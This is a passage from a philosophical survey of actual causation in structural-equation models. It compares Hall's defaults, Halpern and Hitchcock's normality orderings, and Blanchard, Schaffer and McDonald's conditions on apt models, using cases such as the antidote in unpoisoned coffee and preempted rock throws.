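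The third concession is that context partly fixes what counts as a default. Hall illustrates this with a rock in a sealed room. The floor holds the rock up, gravity pulls it down and the air presses on it from every side. Yet in most conversations we would say the rock is lying there undisturbed, because we treat the floor and the air as part of the setting. Someone who wanted to know why the rock wasn't falling would have a different default in mind. Hitchcock makes a similar point about levels of description. We ordinarily treat being alive as a default, but a physiologist, who knows how much work it takes to keep a body going, might treat death as one.

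An example that Maudlin takes from Michael McDermott shows how much context can affect our judgments about prevention. Someone catches a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. McDermott reports that when asked whether the catch prevented the ball from hitting the window, nearly everyone at first says no. He then points out that the ball would have hit the window if neither the wall nor the catcher had been there, and asks which of the two prevented it. Nearly everyone now credits the catcher, since the wall did nothing. If a second, infallible catcher replaces the wall, the first catcher seems to deserve the credit from the start, even though the counterfactuals are the same.

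Maudlin's explanation is that people divide the scene in different ways. They can treat the wall and the window as a single system, a "protected window", which remains untouched unless something gets past the wall. A cricket ball is then no threat, so the catcher has nothing to prevent. Or they can treat the window as a system by itself, in which case the ball threatens it and the catcher removes the threat. Maudlin considers both ways legitimate.

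The reduction account can reproduce people's first reaction to the wall and their different reaction to the second catcher. A wall left alone keeps standing, so no permitted variant removes it, and the window's safety never depends on the catch. If a catcher's readiness is deviant, we can remove the second catcher, and then the window's safety depends on the first. The account has more difficulty explaining why people change their minds about the wall, because McDermott's question reverses their verdict without altering what a wall does when left alone. Hall could say that the question changes the context, and therefore the default. But then whether the catcher protected the window depends partly on how people are thinking about the wall, and not only on the wall, the ball and the catcher.

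### A world in which nothing is a default

Some systems may have no default states. Hall's example is a four-colour cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together in steps, following a rule that fixes each cell's next colour from the present colours of the cells around it. A cell's neighbours always affect its next colour, and no colour is a resting state that a cell takes when nothing acts on it.

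Without defaults, the reduction account has only the actual values to work with, and only the but-for test remains. Maudlin uses a similar world to show how little that test settles. He starts from the Game of Life, John Conway's automaton in which each cell is either empty or occupied, depending on the previous state of the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. Maudlin replaces Conway's simple rules with 512 coin tosses, one to fix what follows each possible block. Some pairs of blocks will then differ in only one cell and still have the same result. Suppose that the block with that cell occupied is the one that occurs. Was the occupied cell part of the cause of what followed?

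One can argue that it was not, because the result would have been the same without it. One can also argue that it was, because this world's laws connect whole blocks to results, and the other block is in effect a backup that would have produced the same result under a different law. Both sides agree on what would have happened in every case. Maudlin leans towards the second view but thinks each has a point. He suggests that the only proper causes at the fundamental level in such a world are complete patterns. The cause of a cell's state is the whole 3-by-3 block one step earlier, the cause of that block is the 5-by-5 block one step before it, and so on.

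Hall suspects that the mind resembles his automaton more than it resembles a neuron diagram. A belief or a desire is not obviously a departure from some state that the mind would be in if nothing acted on it. If he is right, questions about whether one mental state caused another may lack the clear answers that people expect from examples about rocks and poison. But the absence of defaults at one level of description doesn't rule them out at another. Maudlin points out that people can often describe a system in quasi-Newtonian terms on a large scale even when its basic laws don't have that form. For example, a sleeping person will normally stay asleep until something wakes them, however the underlying processes work.

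### What verdicts on cases are evidence for

All these arguments appeal to intuitive verdicts. Hall takes such verdicts as evidence that people have a useful concept of causation, which a theory should identify, rather than as data that the theory must reproduce one by one. A theory may therefore overrule an intuition if the resulting concept is clearer and serves the same purpose. This makes the argument for defaults more robust, because it no longer depends on everyone agreeing about the bodyguards. But it also raises the question of what a concept of causation that is sensitive to defaults is for, which Hall doesn't answer.

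Maudlin's partial answer is that thinking in terms of natural behaviour and interference makes it much easier to predict roughly what will happen from very little information. That would explain why people look for defaults wherever they can, but not why they should care which of two threats did the damage once it is done. Hitchcock points out that we can already work out from the equations of a causal model what would have saved the victim. In his view, we need the notion of an actual cause specifically for judging responsibility after the fact. He can therefore let practical considerations affect verdicts about actual causes while holding that the structure the equations describe is objective. He also suspects that the verdicts reflect several conflicting factors rather than a single coherent concept.

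Two cases from Maudlin give some support to that suspicion. In a basketball game, the centre catches a long pass and hands the ball to a forward, who scores. If the centre had missed the pass, another forward behind him would have caught it, and the team would still have scored. The centre still gets credit for an assist. In a car dealership, a greeter sends a customer to a salesman, who sells him a car. If the greeter had not been there, the customer would have run into another salesman, who would also have sold him a car. Maudlin thinks the greeter can't claim credit for the sale, and he notes that the same neuron diagram could represent both stories.

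Defaults do not distinguish these two cases. If we take away the second forward, the score depends on the centre, and if we take away the second salesman, the sale depends on the greeter, so the reduction account should count both the centre and the greeter as causes. Maudlin traces the difference to what usually happens, since a team that misses such a pass typically doesn't score, while most customers would find a salesman without a greeter's help. Someone who thinks the greeter did contribute to the sale can keep Hall's account as it stands, but anyone who shares Maudlin's verdict needs a notion of what is typical, which a system's behaviour when left alone does not supply.

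## Halpern and Hitchcock's answer: ranking possibilities by normality

Halpern includes typicality in his definition of an actual cause. He starts from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's observation that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change exceptional features of what led up to it and leave the routine ones alone. Suppose a commuter leaves work at 5.30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. Leaving at 5.20 might also have got him home on time, but people blame the traffic.

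### Ranks for possible situations

Halpern gives every possible situation a rank, which is a whole number or infinity. Rank 0 is for reasonably normal situations, rank 1 for somewhat normal ones, rank 2 for quite abnormal ones, and so on. A situation is any combination of values for the model's variables, even one that breaks the equations, because interventions can produce such combinations. The ranks give a precise meaning to statements about what is typical. For example, "People typically do not poison coffee" is true if nobody poisons the coffee in any of the lowest-ranked situations.

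The ranking function, written κ, adds one requirement to the 2005 definition. Clause (a) asked for an alternative value x′ of the candidate cause and a setting w′ of the off-path variables that together prevent the outcome. The amended clause is:

- [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and there is a situation s in which X = x′ and W = w′ such that κ(s) ≤ κ(s*), where s* is the actual situation.

The witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened, and the rest of the definition stays the same. Halpern first considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal, but he gave this up because it gives the wrong result in some elections. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six voters should count as a cause of the victory. But if all ways of voting are equally normal, no witness is more normal than the actual result, so the strict version would count none of them as causes.

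When Suzy and Billy throw simultaneously, both throws still count as causes under the amended clause. Suppose children don't typically throw rocks at windows, so that the situation has rank 0 if neither child throws, rank 1 if one does and rank 2 if both do. The actual situation has rank 2, and the witness for Billy's throw, in which neither throws, has rank 0, so the clause allows it. The same holds for Suzy's throw.

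For the coffee example, Halpern proposes ranks that follow the same pattern, shown in the middle column below. He says that these ranks exclude the witness, in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing.

| Situation | Halpern's ranks | Ranks that exclude the witness |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, no antidote | 0 | 0 |
| Antidote only (actual) | 1 | 1 |
| Poison only (witness) | 1 | 2 |
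| Poison and antidote | 2 | 3 |

In fact, the antidote still counts as a cause under his ranks, because the witness and the actual situation both have rank 1, and the amended clause allows a witness that is exactly as normal as the actual situation. The ranks would give the intended verdict under the strict requirement that Halpern rejected. The weaker requirement gives that verdict only if poison alone is less normal than an antidote alone, as in the last column.

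The correction is easy to accept, since poisoning someone is a crime and adding an unneeded antidote is merely odd. But the verdict now depends on how odd adding the antidote is. Suppose that at a royal court someone poisons a drink every few months, but nobody has ever added an antidote without evidence of poison. If we rank by frequency, the antidote alone is less normal than the poison alone. The clause then admits the witness, and the antidote becomes a cause of the victim's survival. But an antidote is no more useful in an unpoisoned cup because people rarely add one. The corrected ranks give the right verdict in the original story, but their reason for it seems to have little to do with why people reach that verdict.

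The ranks do better with the hospital where doctor 1 is assigned to Billy but forgets to treat him, a case that no fixed list of reasonable contingencies could handle. Halpern uses these ranks instead:

- 0 if no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him
- 1 if one doctor is assigned to him and treats him
- 2 if one doctor is assigned to him and nobody treats him
- 3 if one doctor is assigned to him and a different one treats him

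The actual situation has rank 2. The witness for doctor 1's omission, in which he treats Billy, has rank 1 and is allowed. The witness for doctor 2's omission, in which she treats a patient assigned to doctor 1, has rank 3 and is not allowed. If doctor 2 is assigned instead, the verdicts swap.

Halpern's wording doesn't quite imply this result, because it requires only that there be some situation in which X and W have the right values. For doctor 2's omission, W can be empty, and a situation in which doctor 2 is assigned to Billy and treats him has rank 1. A later version of the definition fixes this by specifying that the witness is the situation produced by the intervention, in which doctor 1 is still the one assigned.

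### An ordering with gaps

That later version appears in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, where Halpern and Hitchcock also replace the numbers with an ordering. They write s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′. If s(x′, w′) is the situation that results from setting X to x′ and W to w′ in the actual circumstances, the extra requirement in clause (a) becomes

- s(x′, w′) ⪰ s*

The ordering is transitive, but it can leave two situations incomparable, which means that someone isn't prepared to say that either is more normal or that they are equally normal. Numerical ranks do not allow this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

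Halpern and Hitchcock use a rough guideline to rank whole situations by normality, based on which values are typical for each variable. A situation s is more normal than s′ if some variables have more typical values in s and none has a less typical value. If some variables have more typical values in s and others have more typical values in s′, the two situations are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

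In the coffee story, the typical values are no poison and no antidote. The actual situation is more typical with respect to the poison, and the witness is more typical with respect to the antidote, so the two situations are incomparable. The witness is then not at least as normal as the actual situation, so the antidote is not a cause. We no longer have to decide how odd an unneeded antidote is. Halpern and Hitchcock present this as an advantage over numerical ranks, which have to put the actual situation above the witness, an ordering that they say "does not seem so natural". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) handles the case the same way. The assassin's restraint is not a cause of the survival either, because it has the same witness, but Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive.

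For yes-or-no variables, the guideline is close to Hall's rule that a permitted variant may contain only actual and default values. Unless there is a special reason to trade one abnormality against another, a witness qualifies only if no variable moves from its typical value to its atypical one. However, Hall applies his rule before removing the candidate cause, while Halpern and Hitchcock assess the situation after removing it. Halpern and Hitchcock also allow many more things to make a value typical.

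The two bodyguards who stage a foiled assassination need more care. If the typical values are again no antidote and no poison, the witness, in which there is poison but no antidote, is more normal than the actual situation, in which there are both. The antidote would then count as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock regard this as a mistake about the ordering, because the second bodyguard's action depends on the first's. They rank the ways in which it could depend on it, from most to least typical:

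1. He never adds poison.
2. He adds poison only if the antidote is already there.
3. He adds poison whether or not the antidote is there.

In the actual situation the second bodyguard is deceitful, as in the second pattern, but in the witness he poisons a drink that contains no antidote, so he behaves like a murderer. The witness is more typical than the actual situation with respect to the antidote but less typical with respect to the second bodyguard's behaviour. The two therefore cannot be ranked by normality, and the antidote is not a cause. In the matching story of an assassin with a backup, nobody poisons the drink in the witness. This is more normal than what happened, so the assassin's poisoning remains a cause of the death.

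This seems a fair account of what is abnormal about the witness. But it departs from Halpern and Hitchcock's assumption that variables typically obey their equations, as they acknowledge. They can restore the assumption by adding a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions, which can be benign, deceitful or murderous. They conjecture that a modeller can always construct a variable that restores it, although the variable might not correspond to anything in the actual situation.

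### Better and worse causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to compare causes. A candidate cause may have several witnesses, and a witness is best if no other is more normal. They expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of the other candidates. This would explain why people say a match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen, since a room without oxygen is much less normal than a room where nobody strikes a match. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the presence of oxygen would be a much better candidate.

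The flowers that die in hot weather because a neighbour doesn't water them make a good worked example, because philosophers agree about the equation and disagree about the causes. Three situations matter:

- the actual one, in which the weather is hot, the neighbour does not water the flowers and they die
- the witness for the heat, in which the weather is cool, the neighbour does not water the flowers and they live
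- the witness for the neighbour's omission, in which the weather is hot, the neighbour waters the flowers and they live

Call these *actual*, *cool* and *watered*. In the table, ≻ means "more normal than" and ≡ means "exactly as normal as".

| View about omissions | Ordering | Verdict on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Helen Beebee, Michael Moore) | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | Not a cause |
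| Causes of a secondary kind (Phil Dowe, Hall) | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | A cause, but a weaker one than the heat |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | cool ≡ watered ⪰ actual | As good a cause as the heat |
| Depends on what the neighbour should have done (Sarah McGrath) | watered ⪰ actual only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers | A cause only in that case |

On the first view, omitting to act is always more typical than acting, so the witness for the neighbour's omission is less normal than the actual situation and fails the amended clause. The other rows relax this view by degrees. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the third awkwardly implies that every other neighbour who failed to water the flowers also caused the flowers' death. The first view is also difficult because it isn't always clear what an omission is. For example, someone who survives poison gas by holding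 their breath could be described as acting or as just failing to breathe.

How highly one cause is graded can depend on how normal another cause is. In an example from the law, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne's negligence is the better cause of the fire if Bob carelessly failed to notice the petrol, but Bob's malice is the better cause if he started the fire on purpose. Halpern and Hitchcock get this result by ranking malice as less typical than negligence, and negligence as less typical than carelessness. The best witness for each person's contribution is a situation without that person's fault, so removing the less typical fault gives the more normal witness.

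To do this they compare the abnormality of two different people's conduct, which their guideline avoids unless there is a special reason. Here the reason is the law's scale of degrees of guilt. But once such comparisons are allowed, someone could also compare a poisoning with an unneeded antidote, which again raises the question of how odd the antidote is. The legal scale would rank the poisoning as less normal and give the right verdict, but a ranking based on how often each happens at the royal court would not.

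### What "normal" covers

Halpern and Hitchcock use "normal" for what happens most often, for what morality, the law or an institution's rules require, and for how something like a heart or a spark plug is supposed to work. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), for example, applies the ranking to a case in which a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens, and the ranking depends on who is supposed to take them. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people slide easily from one meaning to another, sometimes with bad results. For example, schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, treating what most people do as what everyone should do.

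The meanings can also conflict. Suppose the neighbour promised to water the flowers but is notoriously unreliable. The omission breaks a promise, yet it is what everyone expected. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame the neighbour's omission less, and would blame the homeowner for choosing such a neighbour, but they deliberately leave the matter open in their formalism. They want a framework that can represent any answer to the empirical question of which considerations influence people's causal judgments, and to the philosophical question of which ones should.

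Hall, by contrast, wants to know what causation is. For him, defaults explain why two situations with matching equations really differ in what caused what, even if context helps to determine the defaults. Halpern and Hitchcock think objectivity lies in the equations rather than in actual causation. When two people disagree about the neighbour, the ordering shows where they differ without implying that either has misunderstood the situation. *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) objects that actual causation at least seems to be objective.

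Their approach also offers an answer to a question Hall left open, which is what purpose a default-sensitive concept of causation serves. They cite a proposal by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe that such judgments typically identify what one should correct. If a professor has broken a rule by taking a pen and an assistant has not, it makes sense to talk to the professor. This is a good reason for people to consider norms when they assign responsibility, but it gives less reason to expect the same norms to determine whether an antidote did anything in an unpoisoned cup.

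Halpern and Hitchcock admit in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that this flexibility lets a modeller block any causal claim by choosing an ordering in which the actual situation is more normal than every witness. They reply that an ordering, like a choice of variables, needs a defence, and that psychology and law suggest what a good defence would look like. For instance, if a seat belt met the legal standard but broke under extreme forces, people would blame the violence of the accident and not the belt. We must also be able to apply the norm before we know what caused what. A rule such as "don't cause problems" would be no use, because we can't tell whether someone has broken it until we have decided what caused the problem.

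### Routine causes and an unneeded umbrella

Suppose a timer switches on a street lamp at dusk, as it does every evening. If the timer had not worked, the lamp would have stayed dark. But the timer usually works and is supposed to work, so the witness, in which it fails, is less normal than the actual situation. The amended definition therefore implies that the timer did not cause the lamp to come on. Hall's account avoids this result because it counts anything that passes the but-for test in the actual situation as a cause, however normal it is.

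A referee raised a general version of this worry with Halpern and Hitchcock. They reply that the equations already represent every dependence equally, and that judgments of actual causation are useful partly because they are selective. This is reasonable when people name the match as the cause of a fire and ignore the oxygen, but less convincing for the timer, which anyone would mention if asked what turned on the lamp.

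The definition can also err in the other direction, by readmitting bogus prevention. Suppose it rains every afternoon in a certain city, and a clerk who always forgets his umbrella gets wet on the way home. One afternoon it doesn't rain. The clerk happens to have borrowed an umbrella, puts it up without looking at the sky and arrives home dry:

- Dry = No rain or Umbrella

All three variables have the value 1. The umbrella did not keep him dry, because there was no rain. But the witness, in which it rains and he has no umbrella, is more normal than what actually happened, so the amended clause allows it, and the umbrella counts as a cause of his arriving home dry.

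The equation, the actual values and now the ordering all match those of the simultaneous throws. Neither child typically throws, just as the weather is typically not dry and the clerk typically has no umbrella. So the argument against definitions that use only equations and actual values also applies to definitions that add this ordering. If Billy's throw is a cause of the shattering under such a definition, the umbrella must also be a cause of the clerk's staying dry.

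One could reply that frequency is the wrong standard here. Halpern and Hitchcock say something similar to readers who think poisoning drinks is normal for an assassin, answering that it is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. That answer doesn't apply to rain, which is neither wrong nor, in this city, unusual. One could instead treat dry weather as the default in Hall's sense, on the grounds that something has to produce rain. The framework allows this, and the umbrella is then not a cause. But the framework also allows ranking by frequency, and if the only reason to prefer Hall's standard is that it gives the right verdict, the ordering does not explain the verdict.

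Merely using the ordering in a different way does not help either. For instance, a definition could designate some situations as defaults and test candidate causes against those instead of against the actual situation. If the defaults are simply the most normal situations, the umbrella and Billy's throw still match in every respect. If the modeller chooses the defaults on other grounds, the definition can separate the two cases, but it then relies on information that the ordering does not contain, and the modeller has to defend the choice separately.

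In a footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock describe an "arguably preferable" treatment of the bogus antidote that doesn't appeal to normality. They add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, and let the victim survive if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it. The new variable's actual value is 0, and when clause (b) returns it to that value in a poisoned cup, the victim dies despite the antidote. Even the 2005 definition therefore no longer counts the antidote as a cause. Adding a variable for whether the umbrella stops any rain gives the same result in the clerk example, however often it rains. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) argues that added variables can also distinguish the stories behind other apparent counterexamples.

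## Blanchard and Schaffer's answer: better variables instead of defaults

Halpern and Hitchcock treat a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison as an afterthought to a theory of normality. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, make such variables their main answer to the problem of isomorphic models. They regard the three-variable model of the antidote case as impoverished because it omits crucial information. Separately, they distrust defaults because they suspect that default effects reflect general biases in people's thinking rather than the concept of causation.

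Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, describes Blanchard and Schaffer's proposal as a heuristic. When two models are isomorphic but the causal verdicts differ, we should suspect that at least one of the models is inadequate. Alone, this heuristic would protect any definition of causation from any counterexample, because a defender could always blame the model. Blanchard and Schaffer therefore need conditions for identifying inadequate models before we look at the verdicts.

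### Conditions on an apt model

An apt model must first be accurate. If Suzy's rock is too light to break glass, "Shatters = Suzy throws or Billy throws" is false, however well chosen the variables are. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald builds on Blanchard and Schaffer's proposal. Between them, that paper and McDonald's survey of aptness trace six further conditions to their chapter:

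- Exclusivity: the values of a single variable cannot occur together. A variable for a child's height can have the values "up to 36 inches" and "over 36 inches", but not "over 36 inches" and "over 40 inches".
- Exhaustivity: the values cover every way things could have gone. If Suzy might have thrown a brick, a variable with only the values "throws a rock" and "throws nothing" leaves something out.
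- Distinctness: different variables represent events that are independent of each other in logic and meaning, and neither event is part of the other. "Suzy throws" and "Suzy throws hard" should not be two variables.
- Serious possibilities: the model represents only alternatives worth taking seriously. A model of why someone's flowers died should not include the possibility that the Queen waters them.
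- Essential structure: the model has "enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation". The three-variable antidote model fails because it has no variable for neutralisation.
- Stability: adding more variables does not overturn the verdicts. The three-variable model fails this condition when Suzy's rock arrives first, because adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits changes the verdict on his throw.

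Some of these conditions give results that other writers use defaults to get. If the Queen's watering the flowers is not a serious possibility, no apt model contains it, so her failure to water them cannot count as a cause of their death. The distinctness condition can handle the railway switch, where the stricter definition wrongly counted the engineer's flip as a cause of the train's arrival only because the two tracks had separate variables. McDonald points out that if there could only be one train, it cannot be on both tracks at the same time, so the two variables are not distinct. In a model without them, the flip does not count as a cause.

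Both solutions depend on what counts as possible. If there could have been a second train, the two track variables are distinct, and the flip is a cause. McDonald also warns that if human interests decide which possibilities are serious, then what caused what depends partly on those interests. People make the same complaint about normality, so the fourth condition is safer than normality for a realist about causation only if someone can state it without mentioning human interests.

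The condition that matters for the antidote case, essential structure, is also the vaguest. Blanchard and Schaffer concede that it corresponds to the "vague idea" of not using impoverished models. Nappo objects that their proposal is hard to assess without a fuller account of how to choose variables, and much depends on that choice in the antidote case.

### A variable for neutralised poison

Let P be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, A be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and S be 1 if the victim survives. The original equation is S = not-P or A. Now add N, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises poison:

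- N = P and A
- S = not-P or N

The actual values are P = 0, A = 1, N = 0 and S = 1. For every setting of P and A, the victim's fate is the same as in the original model.

As Halpern and Hitchcock noted, the antidote is then no longer a cause of the survival under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition. N depends on the antidote only if there is poison, so any witness must set P to 1. But clause (b) fails, because if N is reset to its actual value of 0, the antidote doesn't work and the victim dies.

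The 2015 definition gives the same result. It holds other variables only at their actual values, and without poison the victim survives with or without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause by itself. It is not part of a joint cause either. If we hold N at 0 and let the assassin poison the coffee, the victim dies, so the assassin's restraint is a cause by itself and adding the antidote to it would be superfluous.

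The new model has the structure of preemption. If R is 1 when the assassin refrains, the equations become N = A and not-R, and S = R or N. Compare the case in which Suzy's rock reaches the target first:

- Billy hits = Billy throws and not Suzy throws
- Shatters = Suzy throws or Billy hits

Halpern and Hitchcock also had a variable for Suzy's rock hitting, but McDonald notes that the solution doesn't need it. The assassin's restraint corresponds to Suzy's throw, and the antidote to Billy's. Both the antidote and Billy's rock are backups that would have produced the outcome if needed.

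So the antidote case still has an isomorphic twin, but the verdicts on the antidote and on Billy's throw are now the same. The assassin's restraint could still cause trouble, because it has the same role in the model as Suzy's throw. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering implied that the restraint was not a cause of the survival, and anyone who shares that verdict faces a new conflict. This conflict is much milder, since it isn't strange to say that the victim survived because the assassin had a change of heart.

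### A variable for active poison

The original model also omits whether the coffee contains active poison, meaning poison that nothing has neutralised. McDonald does not consider a variable for this, and the comparison below is a new calculation from the definitions. Call the variable D, and add it to the original model instead of N:

- D = P and not-A
- S = not-D

D is actually 0. This model also matches the original for every setting of P and A, and it describes how the victim would die at least as well as the model with N does. But the antidote is again a cause under the 2005 definition. As before, the witness has poison and no antidote, so D is 1 and the victim dies. If we put the antidote back and leave the poison in, D is 0 and the victim survives. Returning D to its actual value changes nothing, because D is already 0, so clause (b) holds.

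On the 2015 definition, the antidote is part of a cause, because the victim stays alive if we take away only the antidote or add only the poison, but dies if we do both.

We can also include both variables. Whether the poison is active then depends directly on whether anything has neutralised it. The equations are D = P and not-N, and N = P and A as before. If we set P to 1 and return N to its actual value of 0, the poison is active and the victim dies despite the antidote. Clause (b) fails, as it did with N alone.

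| Added variable | Equation for survival | Antidote under the 2005 definition | Antidote under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S = not-P or A | Cause | Part of a cause |
| N | S = not-P or N | Not a cause | Not part of a cause |
| D | S = not-D | Cause | Part of a cause |
| N and D | S = not-D | Not a cause | Not part of a cause |

Blanchard and Schaffer use Hitchcock's weaker test, which allows variables off the path to take non-actual values. It gives the same results as the 2005 definition in all four rows.

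Adding a variable is therefore not enough, and Blanchard and Schaffer need a reason to prefer N to D. Simplicity favours D, since survival then depends directly on one variable instead of two. D is not an artificial choice either, because someone testing whether the coffee was safe to drink would look for active poison.

Stability gives some support to N, because adding N to the model with D overturns the verdict on the antidote, whereas adding D to the model with N does not. But nobody can check every variable that someone might add later, and Stability doesn't explain why neutralisation in particular should matter.

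Halpern and Hitchcock's remark about late preemption suggests another reason. They said a model can distinguish a real cause from a preempted one only if some variable's value depends on which of them was the actual cause. D is 0 both when there was never any poison and when the antidote neutralised it, so its value doesn't show which of the two kept the victim alive. N has different values in the two cases. But we would have to know what saved the victim before we could use this reason to choose the model.

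This matters more to Blanchard and Schaffer than to Halpern and Hitchcock, who already regard the choice of variables as partly subjective. If Blanchard and Schaffer also treated the choice between N and D as partly subjective, the verdict on the antidote would depend on a modeller's choice, much as it depends on the choice of a normality ordering in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory.

### Evident Mediation

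McDonald tries to say which structure is essential without mentioning actual causes or norms. She starts with what happens to the equations when we insert a variable W between two others, X and Z. W mediates between X and Z if X appears in the equation for W and W appears in the equation for Z. There are then two possibilities:

- W fully mediates if it replaces X in the equation for Z.
- W partially mediates if X and W both appear in the equation for Z.

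Suppose only Suzy throws a rock, and we add a variable for whether it hits the window. The shattering now depends directly on the hit, and her throw no longer appears in the equation for the shattering. The hit fully mediates the throw's effect, and leaving it out of the model does no harm. Models have to omit most such events, because there are countless stages between any cause and its effect.

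McDonald's requirement, which she calls Evident Mediation, is that an apt model must explicitly represent every event that we could add as a partially mediating variable between any two of its variables without making the model inaccurate.

In the original antidote model, survival depends directly on P and A. If we add N, it replaces A in the equation for survival, but P remains and also appears in the equation for N. So N partially mediates between the poison and survival. Because the original model omits N, it is not apt.

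If we instead add D to the original model, D replaces both P and A in the equation for survival. D fully mediates, so Evident Mediation does not require it. A model with D but not N is also not apt. If we add N to it, the equation for D becomes "P and not-N", and P also appears in the equation for N, so N partially mediates between the poison and the active poison. The model with N does not need D, because D would replace both P and N in the equation for survival and so would again fully mediate.

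Evident Mediation therefore favors N over D without relying on our intuitions about the antidote. This requirement gives Blanchard and Schaffer the kind of reason they lacked, provided it has some justification besides its success in this case.

McDonald's justification relies on how definitions of actual cause test for dependence: they hold some things fixed, including things that depend on the candidate cause. She calls dependence of this kind de facto dependence. In the antidote case, the victim's survival does not simply depend on the assassin's restraint, because the antidote would have neutralised any poison, but it does depend on the restraint if we hold fixed that no neutralisation occurs. A partially mediating variable represents what we need to hold fixed, so we can't apply the test properly to a model that lacks it.

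The same reasoning supports the usual treatment of preemption. When Suzy's rock arrives first, modellers add a variable for whether Billy's rock hits. Evident Mediation requires this variable because it partially mediates between Suzy's throw and the shattering, so adding it is not just a trick to get the right answer, though it can look like one. In another case, Billy would have thrown only if Suzy had not, and a model with just her throw and the shattering shows no dependence between them. Evident Mediation then requires a variable for Billy's throw. When we hold fixed that he doesn't throw, we find that the shattering depends on Suzy's throw.

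McDonald also offers a general answer to bogus prevention. Hall worried that structural equations cannot distinguish a neighbourhood patrol that lets a family sleep peacefully by stopping a burglary from one that is on duty when nobody attempts one. If a model represents the threat, we can always add a variable for whether the patrol stops a burglary, and this variable partially mediates between the threat and the family's sleep. The patrol then counts as a cause of the peaceful night when burglars come, and only as a backup when they don't.

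### How much the requirement demands

One worry about Evident Mediation is that no finite model could satisfy it. When a player strikes a cue ball and sinks the 8-ball, any number of events could have prevented this, such as something blocking the cue ball or the ball exploding. A model might seem to need a variable for each of these events.

McDonald replies that such variables usually don't mediate. If nothing near the table could block the ball, striking it makes no difference to whether a blocking occurs. The variable would matter only if the model already included something that could block the ball. Likewise, if nobody gives the victim an antidote, a model with variables only for the poison and survival doesn't need N, because no neutralisation would occur with or without the poison. Evident Mediation also applies to only one new variable at a time. If the gravitational pull of Billy's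 rock keeps Suzy's on course, representing this would take at least two new variables, one for the position of each rock, so Evident Mediation doesn't require them.

These replies keep models finite, but they make the requirement depend on which variables are already in the model. A modeller who leaves out the antidote can leave out neutralisation too. This does no harm if we only want to know about the poison, but it means we can't use Evident Mediation to decide which threats and safeguards to include.

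It is also hard to know whether a model satisfies the requirement. McDonald suggests checking whether any partially mediating variable is obviously missing, and whether the model reproduces our causal intuitions. The second check carries the same danger as Blanchard and Schaffer's heuristic, because anyone who dislikes a model's result can always say that a variable must be missing. McDonald answers that whether a model satisfies the requirement doesn't depend on our intuitions, even if we use them as evidence, and that anyone who rejects the result has to produce the missing variable. This is reasonable, but it still leaves the theory less able to correct our intuitions than a complete definition would.

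Combining Evident Mediation with Distinctness raises a more specific difficulty. Evident Mediation requires us to add N to the model with D only if the enlarged model would be accurate, and an accurate model needs distinct variables. Suppose that the assassin's dose is the only poison that could be in the coffee. The antidote would either neutralise it or leave it active, so N and D could not both be 1. They would therefore not be distinct, and Evident Mediation would not require us to add N. The model with D would then still be apt. McDonald, like Hitchcock, counts something as a cause if it satisfies the definition in at least one apt model, so the antidote would be a cause after all.

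But on the same assumption, N could not appear in a model with P either. If the assassin refrained, there could be no poison to neutralise, so "P = 0" and "N = 1" could not both hold. Anyone who uses N must therefore allow that the poison could have come from someone else. Some of the poison could then be active while the antidote has neutralised the rest, so N and D are distinct and Evident Mediation excludes the model with D.

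This rescues the preference for N, but it relies on a second source of poison that the story never mentions. The railway case needed the opposite assumption, since flipping the switch stops being a cause only if there could not have been a second train. McDonald's survey offers a way to allow both assumptions. She suggests that a model is accurate only relative to a range of background possibilities, which could be narrow for the train and wide for the poison. However, the difference between the ranges would then need some justification other than that it gives the right verdicts.

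### The staged assassination

Blanchard and Schaffer's method does less for the staged assassination, in which the antidote itself triggers the poisoning. In McDonald's version, a bodyguard spills antidote into a king's coffee by accident, and an assassin who is obliged to poison the king, but doesn't want to kill him, sees this and adds the poison. With the same letters as before, and with N added, the equations are:

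- P = A
- N = P and A
- S = not-P or N

All four variables have the value 1. The model no longer matches the three-variable model of the assassin with a backup. Yet the antidote still counts as a cause of the survival, because the victim dies if we take away the antidote and hold the poison in place.

According to McDonald, Blanchard and Schaffer argue that the added variable is useful anyway. It lets the model represent the possibility that the antidote triggers the poisoning and then fails to work, so that the antidote causes the death. They think this possibility explains why it sounds wrong to say that the antidote caused the survival. They suggest that the remaining error may lie in the definition of actual cause, and that a better definition could treat the two cases differently now that their models differ. Breaking the isomorphism does make such a definition possible, but someone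 still has to find it and show that it works in other cases.

McDonald is inclined to say that no error is left to correct. The equation for N is true only if the bodyguard added enough of the right antidote to neutralise whatever poison the assassin used, and it doesn't sound so wrong to say that this caused the king to survive. She also takes up Blanchard and Schaffer's suggestion that people resist the verdict because calling someone's action a cause of survival normally gives that person credit. The bodyguard deserves none, since his action also created the danger.

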